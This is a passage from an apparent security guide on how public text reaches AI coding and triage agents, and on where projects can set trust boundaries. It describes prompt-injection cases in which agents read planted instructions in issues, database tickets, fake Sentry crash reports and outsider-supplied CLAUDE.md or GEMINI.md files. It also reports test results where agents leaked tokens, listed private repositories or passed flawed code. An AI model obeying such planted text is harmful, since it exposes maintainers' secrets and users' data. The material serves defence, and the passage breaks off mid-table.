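Lockdown mode also suits a project's own collaborators but is of little use to people reading someone else's repository. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test on a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server refused to show an outsider's issue, as intended, but it also refused to show one from somebody who should have had push access. The error message suggests that the tester's token had no permission to look up an issue author's rights, so the check failed for both issues. Blocking both is safer than showing issues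 whose authors can't be checked.

Bridges weaken lockdown too. The server checks the account that posted the text, so a stranger's message will probably pass if a bot with push access copied it. Lockdown also doesn't apply to private repositories, so if a support desk files customers' emails as issues in one, the assistant will receive all of them.

### Customer messages in a database

An assistant can also read public text without using a tracker. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a finding by the company General Analysis about Supabase, a database provider for applications. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, which are rows in the application's database containing customers' messages. Cursor reads them through an account that bypasses row-level security, the rules that normally limit each user to certain rows.

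Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms how the attack works. An attacker writes a message telling the developer's assistant to fetch private data and add it to a field the attacker can see, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the private rows.

Supabase disputed the claim that its MCP server bypasses database protections. It says row-level security remains in force but concedes that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. The distinction would not matter much to a customer whose data leaked. Supabase also said in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way, though it has a strong interest in saying so.

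Supabase responded with a read-only mode, a way to limit the assistant to one project, and settings that turn off groups of tools. Read-only mode blocks this attack because the assistant can't write the stolen data back to the database. The assistant could still read the data and send it out through another tool, and Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode.

Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any instructions inside them, tested these warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with models that look for dangerous content. The company said these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. It now tells developers never to connect an agent to production data, and to use a development copy or anonymised records instead. This removes most of the private data that an attacker could want, but a copy that includes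 real customers' messages also includes any instructions in those messages.

### Crash reports that anyone can send

People wrote the tickets and emails in these cases, so a careful maintainer would probably list them. Crash reports are easier to miss because they look like output from the project's own program. Sentry, a widely used error-tracking service, collects them from running applications and shows them to developers. An application identifies itself to Sentry with a key called a DSN. As Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains, this key only lets its holder submit reports, and Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to include in a web page's code.

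Accepting crash reports from the public was reasonable while only people read them, since an attacker could do little more than waste a developer's time. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* describes how that changed in 2026. An attacker copies a website's Sentry key and submits an invented crash report that includes instructions. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents did this even when they were instructed to ignore such content.

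Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on its test reports. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes the 2,388 as organisations with exposed DSNs. These keys are public by design, so the count doesn't show how many of the organisations let a coding agent read their errors. The smaller number is more worrying because real agents ran the code, which Tenet confirmed at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Tenet reports more than 100 agents but SC Media reports more than 100 companies, so the number of separate organisations is slightly uncertain.

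Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Sentry added a filter for one specific string. An attacker can presumably get past the filter by using different text. SC Media reports that a broader fix remains difficult because the agents treat untrusted text as commands, which Sentry can't change. Projects that use Sentry this way should assume the route is still open.

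The same reasoning applies to any data that outsiders can influence. Server logs contain the addresses and browser names that visitors send, and analytics tools may record search terms. If an agent reads these while it has command-line access, they belong in the inventory, even though they aren't feedback.

### How many attacks to expect

An inventory shows which routes are open but not how often anyone tries them. The best evidence on this is Nakibly and Babo's census of 142.7 million items from GitHub. They collected every public issue and pull request created there between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95.1 million. To reach back to August 2025 and include comments, they added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity.

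They then searched these items for hidden HTML comments and found some in about 4.9 million. They narrowed these down with language models and compared them with projects' own templates to remove text that GitHub had inserted automatically. Reviewers then read each of the remaining 5,251 items and found hidden text for an AI in 2,281. Most of it came from projects giving instructions or passing messages to their own agents.

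Only 43 were attacks, which Nakibly and Babo define as text intended to make another party's agent act against that party. Of these, 39 were in issues and four were in pull requests. Nakibly and Babo sort the attacks by goal.

| Goal | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | An issue in OpenAI's Codex repository posed as new instructions for the labelling agent and asked it to contact an outside server |
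| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | The Kings_Herald request for a million points |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | An issue in Microsoft's Agent Framework repository claimed to have passed review and told the triage agent to let it through |

In the Microsoft example, an attacker targeted the boundary between the public and the queue. The project used a triage agent to keep out unsuitable reports, and the attacker tried to get that agent to approve one.

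Twenty-four of the attacks were written for a particular kind of agent that the project ran: 17 for a triage agent, five for an agent in automatic testing and two for a code reviewer. The other 19 addressed any agent that read them. Nine attacks used the real names of the target's tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learned only from the project's workflow files. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour for testing, so some of the attackers may have been hunting for bug bounties. A project can't easily tell bounty hunters from malicious attackers, and its secrets leak in both cases.

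There were 43 attacks in 142.7 million items, or one in about 3.3 million. This low average is not very useful because the attacks were concentrated. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Eleven others came from a single account, which planted instructions in its own repositories telling visiting agents to follow the account and star its projects. Those eleven attacks are little help in estimating the risk to a maintainer's queue.

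Google's Gemini CLI better shows what a prominent project faces. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the census found attacks at numbers 21573, 28574, 28575 and 28901. That is four in 7,329 consecutive numbers, or about one in 1,800.

This overstates the rate, since the range begins and ends with an attack. Without those two, there are two attacks among 7,327 numbers, or about one in 3,700. The project used these numbers in 165 days, so at the lower rate it would be attacked about every twelve weeks. Even this estimate is based on only two issues, which somebody filed on the same day in one of the most heavily attacked repositories in the census.

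The census probably also undercounts. Before June it relied on GH Archive, which is far from complete. In August 2026 the archive held only about 2% of the issues that the full collection found. The archive has also lacked pull request descriptions since October 2025, and it is the census's only source of comments.

The most important limit is that Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so all the counts in their census are lower bounds. They left out instructions written in an issue's visible title, where Khan put his when he tested Cline's workflow. Hiding text helps an attacker fool a maintainer who reads the issue before an agent does. Attackers have less reason to hide text where an agent starts on every new issue, so the census may miss the most attacks in the projects with the weakest separation.

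Suppose the spreadsheet converter receives 500 issues and pull requests a year. It would receive a hidden attack about once every 6,600 years at the average rate, and about once every seven years at Gemini CLI's lower rate. The true figure depends mostly on whether anybody has a reason to target the project. Kings_Herald had no stars on GitHub when one of its own players targeted it. These estimates also exclude the converter's support email, feedback form and crash reports, because the census covered only GitHub.

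## Choosing where to put the boundary

Once a project knows how public text reaches its agents, it can choose for each route whether to block the text or let an agent read it and then restrict what that agent may do. Computer scientists worked out rules for this choice long before language models, because ordinary programs can also corrupt good data after reading bad data.

### Two older models of trust

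In 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level that expresses how far people can rely on it. Under his strict rule, a program must not read data below its own level, since bad data could corrupt its work. Nor can it write to anything above its level, since it could pass the corruption on. A more lenient version, the low-water-mark rule, lets a program read anything, but its level drops to that of any less trusted data it reads.

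Suppose a project puts its maintainers' instructions and its main branch at a high level and public issues at a low one. Under the strict rule, an agent that can change the main branch is not allowed to read issues. Under the low-water-mark rule, it can read an issue, but afterwards it can do only what the stranger who filed the issue can do, which is post text and propose changes from a fork. This is close to David C's rule of thumb about lowering a model's privileges.

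Biba's rule also restricts writing, which is easy to forget. Cline's triage agent read strangers' issues and could then write to a cache that the release workflow trusted. Both versions of the rule forbid this. Under the low-water-mark version, once an agent's level drops, it stays down for the rest of the session. An agent that works through ten issues in one session still has the first stranger's text in its context when it reaches the tenth, so a project should start a fresh session for each task.

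Biba's rules explain how a program loses trust, but not how a bug report could become a trusted task. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this in 1987 with a model based on commercial practice. In their model, only certified procedures may change trusted data. Some of these procedures accept untrusted input, such as the figures a clerk types in from a paper form, and must either turn every possible input into valid trusted data or reject it. Clark and Wilson also separated duties, so that the person who certifies a procedure cannot run it.

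Promotion plays this role in a software project. A maintainer reviews each stranger's report and either rejects it or creates a task from it, so no report becomes a task automatically.

### Where the analogy fails

Software can track trusted and untrusted values through a conventional program, but not reliably through a language model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a model's output the same trust level as the least trusted item in its input, so pasting in one untrusted log lowers the trust level of the whole conversation.

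A reviewer could in principle certify that a short program handles every possible input correctly, but nobody can do this for a language model. A public report therefore doesn't become a trusted task when an AI summarises it, even if the summary looks tidy.

A maintainer doesn't meet Clark and Wilson's standard either, because she gets tired and strangers can mislead her. But she has the advantage of knowing what the project wants, and she can write down only that. Even then, an integrity level records who could have influenced a text, not whether the text is right, so if she misdiagnoses the crash herself, her diagnosis still enters the queue with full trust.

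A coding agent also couldn't do much under the strict rule, because it has to read library documentation, error messages and code written by people outside the project. A project can instead keep out the channels where any stranger can write at any time, and accept some risk from the rest.

### The cost of enforcing the rules inside an agent

Researchers have tried to enforce similar rules with ordinary software around the model, so that an agent can read untrusted text without obeying it. One such system, CaMeL, uses two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call and under what conditions. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and supplies values to the program, but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can refuse a call that breaks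 a policy. Untrusted text can still affect which planned branch the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured CaMeL's effect on performance in 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a lead agent delegates industrial maintenance work to four others. Across five models, adding CaMeL to every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

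Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. In some tasks, the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. Debugging consists largely of using each result to decide what to check next, so having to plan in advance would probably hurt a coding agent more than it hurt these agents.

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is closer to Biba's low-water-mark rule. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted text behind variable names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also read the contents, but this makes the whole conversation untrusted, and a policy check then blocks consequential actions such as sending money.

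Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. With the checks on, no real attack succeeded. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
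| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues stress that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. That is a real improvement, but for a project that currently runs an agent without checks, the relevant comparison is between the first and last rows. Average completion across the four environments fell from 84% to 50%. GPT-4o is an old model by now, though, and FIDES did better with the stronger o1.

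Many of the banking failures were by design. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the action once the agent had read the untrusted file. A coding agent told to "fix this issue" is in the same position.

FIDES has a partial way around this. The planning model can ask the quarantined one a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a report describes a crash. A stranger may be able to change the answer, but a yes or no leaves very little room for planted instructions. This looks promising for sorting reports, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that the evaluation of FIDES didn't use this option, so the figures above don't measure how well it works.

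The protection seems worth having. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt after each failure. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

Ma and colleagues also found that the wording of the user's request strongly affected how often attacks succeeded. They separated requests that name an action from requests that leave the action to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where outside content determined the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. A maintainer who writes "accept accented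 file names and add a test" instead of "fix this issue" therefore improves security as well as explaining the job. Specific wording isn't enough protection on its own, though, since attacks on the specific requests still succeeded often.

A project using any of these systems must still consider where its boundary lies. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The first agent retrieved the text as untrusted data. The lead agent put a summary of it in a message to the third agent, which treated the message as its user's request and emailed private data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They stopped it by making the agents pass instructions and data separately, at an average loss of another 3.2 points.

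A triage agent that writes tasks for a coding agent can pass on a stranger's text without showing who wrote it, just as a bridge does. GitHub's *IssueOps* describes a planning assistant that divides a large job into up to six issues for agents. If the assistant works from a public thread, its issues will hide the original author.

### One bug report and four boundaries

A project can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding what reaches the coding agent. There are four common arrangements, called here the open tracker, the approved tracker, the discussion-first tracker and the private queue.

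To compare them, suppose a user of the spreadsheet converter reports that it crashes on files with accented names, and attaches a 300-line log and a sample file. The next day, another account comments that the crash goes away if the converter skips its check on file paths. This is true, but skipping the check would also let a malicious spreadsheet overwrite other files on the user's computer.

#### Open tracker

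In an open tracker, any new issue starts the agent. GitHub's *Creating an issue* states that anyone with read access can create an issue in a repository that has issues enabled. On a public repository, any account can therefore start the agent and write what it reads.

The agent begins work on the crash within minutes, using the report, the log and the sample file. If comments also start runs, the second account starts another the next day, this one about the path check. The maintainer, who has done nothing yet, may find two pull requests waiting, one of them dangerous. An attacker can reach the agent just by opening an issue, as in the Cline case. The project keeps all the user's information but no longer decides whether to do the work.

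This arrangement can be reasonable for triage, which requires far fewer permissions than coding. In GitHub's example, a new issue starts an AI agent that can read the repository but can't write to it, and a separate step posts at most two of the agent's comments. The agent reads untrusted text and can only produce more text at the same integrity level, which Biba's rules allow.

#### Approved tracker

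In an approved tracker, strangers file issues in the same place, but the agent waits for a maintainer to label the issue or assign it to the agent. The agent then reads the public thread.

The maintainer reproduces the crash, agrees that it is a bug and applies the label. This takes her one more click than ordinary triage, and the agent gets the complete log, the sample file and the comment about the path check. She may have dismissed that comment without replying, or it may have arrived after she applied the label, so the agent sees an easy fix with no objection to it.

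If a maintainer must approve each report before the agent starts work, outsiders can no longer start the agent themselves, but they can still write most of what it reads. An attacker needs the maintainer to approve a plausible report without noticing the malicious text in it, such as a hidden passage or a line deep in the log. This arrangement is appealing because the project loses little besides speed.

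Automation can also remove the approval step without anyone noticing. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* describes Issue Monster, a dispatcher that assigns issues to the Copilot coding agent one at a time so that parallel jobs don't interfere with each other. That is sensible for a list of accepted tasks, but if a project let a dispatcher choose from every open issue, issues filed by the public would still reach the agent without approval, only later.

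#### Discussion-first tracker

Some projects send the public to a separate discussion area, and maintainers open an issue only when there is work to do. A user who finds a bug in Ghostty, a terminal program, starts a discussion in the "Issue Triage" category and fills in a template about their setup. Once the discussion has identified a well-understood piece of work, the maintainers move it to the issue tracker, where contributors can start on any issue.

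Ghostty's maintainers tell users that, in their experience, 80–90% of what users take for bugs are misunderstandings, configuration errors or problems with the user's environment. They used to let users open an issue if they had steps to reproduce the bug, but now send those reports to discussions as well. Fizzy's maintainers have adopted a similar rule, which they say makes work easier to sort and prioritise because every open issue is a task the project has agreed on.

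Both projects explain the rule in terms of people's time, not prompt injection. It suits agents for the same reason, since any issue an agent picks up in such a tracker will at least be something the project wants.

The converter's user starts a discussion, and the second account comments there. The maintainer then opens an issue asking for accented file names to work, with the path check left in place. The agent starts from her issue, so if she leaves out the log and the sample file, it has to reproduce the crash from her description.

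An attacker's text can still reach the agent if the maintainer copies it into the issue, if the agent follows the maintainer's link back to the discussion, or if the attacker comments on the issue. Ghostty invites contributors to comment on issues when they need help. This is good for contributors, but it means an agent shouldn't treat the whole thread as the task.

A written rule also doesn't stop anyone from filing an issue directly. If the agent starts on every new issue, software has to check who opened each one.

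#### Private queue

A person can rewrite each accepted report as a task in a private tracker, for an agent that can't read the public channel. Suppose a report describes a crash on accented file names and includes a suggestion about the path check. The person reproduces the crash and writes a test that fails on an accented file name. The agent receives the task and the test, but not the suggestion.

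Such a test can replace much of the log, because it shows the agent exactly what is wrong in a form that the maintainer has inspected. It won't work for every bug. If a crash happens only on a customer's machine, the maintainer may have to copy part of the log, which brings a stranger's text into the queue.

Taking away an agent's token doesn't stop it from reading a public repository's issues, because anyone can read them without logging in. The project also has to remove the tools that fetch issues and restrict the agent's network access. Public feedback can still reach the agent at the end of the job if it posts a public pull request and then revises its work in response to comments.

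An attacker who can't use these paths has to persuade the maintainer to ask the agent for something harmful. This is still possible, but she can ask questions and refuse. This arrangement takes the most work of the four, since she has to write the task, choose the evidence and report the result to the user. Volunteers can't see the queue, and the agent can't check her account of the bug against the original report.

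### Comparing the four

| | Open tracker | Approved tracker | Discussion-first tracker | Private queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the agent reads | Any account | Any account | Maintainers, and anyone who comments on the issue | Maintainers |
| Who can start the agent | Any account | Maintainers | Maintainers, if software checks who opened the issue | Maintainers |
| Remaining path for an attack | Directly from a new issue | Text that the maintainer missed or that arrived later | Comments, copied text and links to the discussion | Copied text, comments on pull requests, or a misled maintainer |
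| Maintainers' work before a run | None | Read the report and approve it | Read the report and write an issue | Read the report, write a task and prepare the evidence |
| What the project loses | Control over what becomes work | Some speed | Logs and steps that nobody copies | Logs and steps that nobody copies, and public view of the queue |

The extra writing may take less time than it seems. Suppose the converter receives 500 supposed bug reports a year and Ghostty's estimate holds for it. At most 50 to 100 would be real bugs, or one or two a week, and probably fewer, because most of what remains is often feature requests, according to the project. Even 100 ten-minute write-ups would take only about 17 hours a year. The maintainers still have to read all 500 reports, but they have to do that in an approved tracker too. In an open tracker, the agent would start work on at least 400 reports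 that weren't bugs in the program.

Ghostty's estimate is based on experience, not a published count, and another project's share could be quite different. A library used only by programmers, for example, might receive better reports.

### The objection from open collaboration

Some people think this separation damages the openness that public projects depend on. In xpe's Hacker News thread, *Why users cannot create Issues directly*, a commenter complained that an investigation into a Ghostty memory leak had spread across discussions, X and Discord without ever becoming an issue. Another user had stopped using Ghostty because of the leak. Someone who wanted to help wouldn't have found the problem in the issue tracker and would have had to look in several other places.

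Ghostty's side replied that an open discussion was still trying to pin down the problem, and that the project would promote the discussion once there was something to act on. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't help a volunteer find the evidence. Discussions can also become a burden. A maintainer of the video downloader yt-dlp announced in *Discussions are for discussing things* that discussions were too difficult to manage, and told users to open issues or join the chat instead.

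Another critic asked what the separation achieves, since maintainers have to read every report anyway and can turn a discussion into an issue, or close a bad issue, with one click. This seems largely right for a project without agents. But when agents work from an open tracker, a new issue starts a run before any maintainer has read it, while a discussion does not.

Feedback and the agents' work queue can also both stay public. Anyone can read Ghostty's discussions and issues, comment on them and look for work in them. Ghostty has a separate, stricter rule that a maintainer must vouch for new contributors before they can submit pull requests. It introduced this rule because AI had made it trivial to produce plausible but poor contributions. A project can keep strangers' text out of its agents' instructions without adopting that rule.

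The objection is much stronger against a private queue. Volunteers may spend a weekend on a bug that an agent is already fixing, and users can't see what the project has decided to do. A project can reduce this harm by publishing a read-only list of its tasks, but somebody has to keep that list up to date.

### Matching the boundary to the agent

A project can use different boundaries for different agents. An open tracker is fine for a triage agent that can only suggest labels or post a couple of comments. For a coding agent that works in isolation and can only propose changes, a discussion-first tracker seems the best default, provided the agent reads the maintainer's issue but not the comments under it. A private queue is worth the effort when the agent can reach customers' data, private code or release credentials. An approved tracker is easiest to justify where outsiders can't write,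 such as in a company's internal repository, as long as no bridge copies customers' messages into it.

A small project can get most of the benefit of a discussion-first tracker without moving anything. The converter's maintainer can leave the user's issue where it is, open a second one in her own words, and let the agent start work only on issues she has opened.

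## Restricting whose text can start the agent

For the converter's agent to work only on issues the maintainer opened, software has to check who opened each one. This check is a trigger filter, which controls whose actions can start a run. A project may also need a content filter, which controls whose text the agent can read once it has started. People often install a trigger filter and assume it also limits what the agent can read.

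Suppose the converter's maintainer asks the agent to fix the user's original crash report in an approved tracker. The trigger filter correctly allows the run, but the agent still reads the second account's advice to skip the path check.

A content filter without a trigger filter has the opposite weakness. Anyone can start a run by filing an issue, but the agent never sees text from untrusted authors. GitHub's *Example* describes public projects with this setup, where strangers' issues use up computing time and tokens. This weakness is less serious, since a stranger can waste the project's money but can't give the agent instructions.

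### How outsiders' text enters a maintainer's run

Some text arrives after the maintainer has looked at the thread, as in the Claude Code action bug that Sood reported. Jha explains in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that the attacker could wait for a maintainer to start Claude, then move the cut-off for new comments forward. Even a working cut-off wouldn't have kept out the path-check comment, because it was already in the thread when the maintainer started the agent.

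Outsiders can also supply files. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Action* (2026), when a maintainer asked Claude to look at a stranger's pull request, the action copied the stranger's branch onto the runner and read its settings for MCP servers from that branch. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* adds that the action enabled every server in those settings unconditionally. The stranger could therefore run their own code on the runner that held the workflow's secrets, without having to fool the model.

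A trigger filter doesn't help here because the person who started the run was authorized to do so. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.74. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, the action now replaces the branch's settings with the target branch's copies before Claude starts.

### What the platforms check by default

The main products now restrict who can start a run, and some also filter what the agent reads. The defaults are mostly sensible, so a project is more likely to cause problems by changing them than by keeping them.

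| Product | Who can start a run by default | How a project can open it to others | Filter on what the agent reads | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code action | Users with write access | `allowed_non_write_users`, `allowed_bots` | Optional list of people whose comments Claude receives | June and November 2026 |
| Codex action | Users with write access | `allow-users`, `allow-bots` | Left to the project | May 2026 |
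| Copilot coding agent | Users with write access | A setting for automations | Leaves out comments from users without write access | June 2025 and May 2026 |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Depends on the workflow's triggers | Choice of triggers | On public repositories, leaves out items below "approved" | May 2026 |

#### Claude Code action

Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes two checks. On issue and pull request events, the user who triggered the event must have write access. The action also rejects bots that the project hasn't listed, which keeps them from triggering Claude in a loop.

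Scheduled runs skip the write-access check because no user triggers them, but they can still read public text. One of Anthropic's examples summarises the project's open issues every morning, so Claude reads a lot of text written by outsiders who can't start the run themselves. The example is reasonable because it gives Claude only two tools, for listing commits and issues, and the summary goes to the run's log.

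The setting that Cline used, `allowed_non_write_users`, turns off the write-access check for named users or for everyone. When a project uses it, the action also tries to remove secrets from the environment of any program Claude starts. Anthropic's *Security* calls the setting a significant risk and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. However, Isbarov and colleagues report that Anthropic's own example of a triage workflow allowed all users and did not restrict Claude's tools, so a maintainer who copied it could have gone against the warning without knowing about it.

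Anthropic warns that the action doesn't check the permissions of bots listed in `allowed_bots`. A project that allows all bots therefore recreates, through its own settings, the vulnerability GMO Flatt Security found. Projects should also avoid confusing the action with `claude-code-base-action`, a lower-level component that neither checks who started the run nor restores trusted settings.

Since January 2026, the action has let a project name the people whose comments Claude should receive, a change listed in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.37*. The setting applies to comments, so a maintainer who mentions Claude on a stranger's issue may still pass along the stranger's description. If Claude also has a tool for fetching issues, it can presumably read the excluded comments.

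#### Codex and Gemini

By default, OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* also lets only people with write access start the agent. The `allow-users` setting adds other people, and `allow-bots`, which is off by default, lets bots bypass the check. OpenAI warns that opening the action to everyone could let strangers use up the project's quota. One sign of this might be a flood of issues asking about Bitcoin mining in an unrelated project. OpenAI also advises projects to clean up issue and pull request text themselves and check it for hidden passages.

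Google's example Gemini pull request reviewer relies on a different barrier. Isbarov and colleagues list it as starting on GitHub's `pull_request` event, for which GitHub withholds secrets when the pull request comes from a fork. An outsider's pull request therefore can't use the project's Gemini key. Google also documents the `pull_request_target` event, which does supply secrets, with a security warning. Neither choice protects a triage agent that starts on new issues, like the one in Google's own repository that leaked its credentials.

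#### Copilot

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced in August that Copilot would act on a pull request comment only if someone with write access mentioned it by name. Maintainers can now discuss a change without Copilot treating every comment as an instruction. GitHub's *About assigning tasks to Copilot* says that only users with write access can set Copilot to work, and that Copilot never receives comments from anyone else. Copilot therefore has both filters for comments, but it still reads the issue itself, where Guan hid his instructions.

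Copilot can also run without anyone assigning it a task. GitHub says a project can set up an automation that starts on an event such as a new issue. By default, GitHub ignores events from users without write access. A project can opt in to accepting them, but GitHub acknowledges that untrusted text could then become part of the prompt. A project that opts in should treat the automation like an open tracker and give it very few tools.

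#### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets users write agent workflows in plain language, with a short block of settings at the top. It has the lockdown mode described earlier, which GitHub says public projects should rarely turn off, except for tasks such as issue triage. It also has a finer control called integrity filtering, in which a gateway checks each item that GitHub's tools return and removes anything below a minimum integrity level before the model sees it.

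GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* bases the levels on who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. GitHub defines them as follows.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from forks; certain trusted bots; everything in a private repository |
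| Unapproved | Items from contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including items from people with no relation to the repository |
| Blocked | Items from accounts the project has blocked |

On public repositories, the minimum is "approved" unless the project changes it. Maintainers can raise individual users or labelled items to that level and check a log of what the gateway removed. This is the best of these content filters because it is on by default in public projects and covers both issues and comments.

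The gateway has two gaps that matter for bridges and triage agents. Like lockdown, it lets through any customer emails that a support desk files in a private repository. It also checks only what the tools return, so a workflow that pastes an issue's title straight into its prompt, as Cline's did, would probably bypass it.

### What author association can tell a filter

Several of these levels depend on author association, and projects often use the same label in their own trigger filters. These are its main values:

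- `OWNER` means the account owns the repository.
- `MEMBER` means the account belongs to the organisation that owns it.
- `COLLABORATOR` means somebody invited the account to work on the repository.
- `CONTRIBUTOR` means the project has accepted at least one commit from the account.
- `FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR` means the account has not committed to this repository before, and `FIRST_TIMER` means it has not committed to anything on GitHub.
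- `NONE` means the account has no relation to the repository.

These labels don't show an account's permissions. A workflow from OpenWrt, a project that makes software for routers, accepts commands from owners, members and collaborators, and a comment in the file describes them as users with write access. But an organisation can give members read access only, and a collaborator may have no more than the triage role. The risk in OpenWrt's case is probably small, since the workflow mainly lets Claude search files and comment on code. Using the same condition for a coding agent would be riskier.

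GitHub lets people hide their membership of an organisation. A hidden member may then appear to a workflow as a `CONTRIBUTOR`, or as `NONE` if they have never committed to the repository. The filter then rejects a real maintainer, who is likely to fix the problem by adding `CONTRIBUTOR` to the list of accepted values.

That fix lets anyone who has ever had a change accepted start the agent. An attacker can earn the label by correcting one spelling mistake in the documentation, and keeps it afterwards. It's safer to check the account's actual permission on the GitHub repository, as the Claude action does, or to keep a short list of named maintainers.

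Filtering by association can also exclude too many people. GitHub suggests "unapproved" as the minimum level for community triage, but a bug reporter who has never contributed code normally has the association `NONE`. A triage agent set to "unapproved" would miss most of the converter's crash reports. A project that wants an agent to read them has to lower the level to "none" and limit what the agent can do with them.

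### GitInject: testing the workflows on GitHub itself

Isbarov and colleagues used GitInject, a framework that runs attacks on live GitHub workflows, to test how much these controls matter. For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository, installs a workflow, and submits an issue or pull request containing the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. Afterward, GitInject checks the result and deletes the repository.

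Most checks looked for direct evidence on GitHub, such as a stolen token in a comment. For attacks meant to make a reviewer miss a flaw, a language model graded the review and the researchers checked every verdict.

The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applies to every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, and 15 succeeded on at least one model. They ran each combination five times per model, and all five runs agreed in every case, but five runs are too few to rule out an occasional success or failure.

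| Attacker's goal | Combinations tested | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewer miss a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the project's bill | 4 | 4 |

The attack on private repositories shows why the two filters need separate attention. Cline's example workflow started whenever anyone wrote "@cline" in a comment, and it passed the issue's description to the agent. A planted request got the agent, running on GPT-4o mini, to list the owner's private repositories in its public reply. Isbarov and colleagues suggest accepting the command only from members and owners. This would stop a stranger from starting the agent, but if a maintainer wrote "@cline" on the stranger's issue, the agent would still receive the same description.

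Running the real workflows revealed attacks that simulators missed. GitHub's standard checkout step copies the repository onto the runner and saves an access token in a file there. Several attacks stole the token from that file, which doesn't exist in a simulated shell. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with three simulators on 69 possible attack routes, of which 14 worked on GitHub. The best simulator missed ten of the 14, and the other two missed all of them.

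Live tests also ruled out an attack that planted instructions in a failed test's output. The instructions got Claude to move a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs when the pull request came from the repository owner's account. When an outsider sent it from a fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub's fork events omit information the workflow needed. The researchers therefore dropped this attack from their results.

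### Why instruction files succeed where descriptions fail

Coding agents look in the repository for a file where maintainers record standing instructions, such as style rules. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. If a workflow checks out an outsider's unmerged pull request, the outsider's version of this file is on the runner when the agent starts.

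The agent's software loads the instruction file as the project's own guidance before the agent examines the changes. A pull request's description arrives later, as part of the task material, and recent models have become fairly good at refusing commands there. They have much less reason to refuse commands in the instruction file, because they can't detect that an outsider supplied it.

Isbarov and colleagues tested this by planting an instruction to reveal the Gemini key in the description and in `GEMINI.md`. It failed in every run on all three Gemini models when it was in the description, and succeeded in every run when it was in `GEMINI.md`. Another attack added a security module with a flaw in how it compared secret tokens, plus an instruction file saying that a separate team reviewed such code. Claude reported that the comparison was fine, though it caught the flaw when the file was absent.

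The table shows how many attacks of each kind succeeded on each model, leaving out the attack on the project's bill.

| Model | Text in an issue or pull request | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
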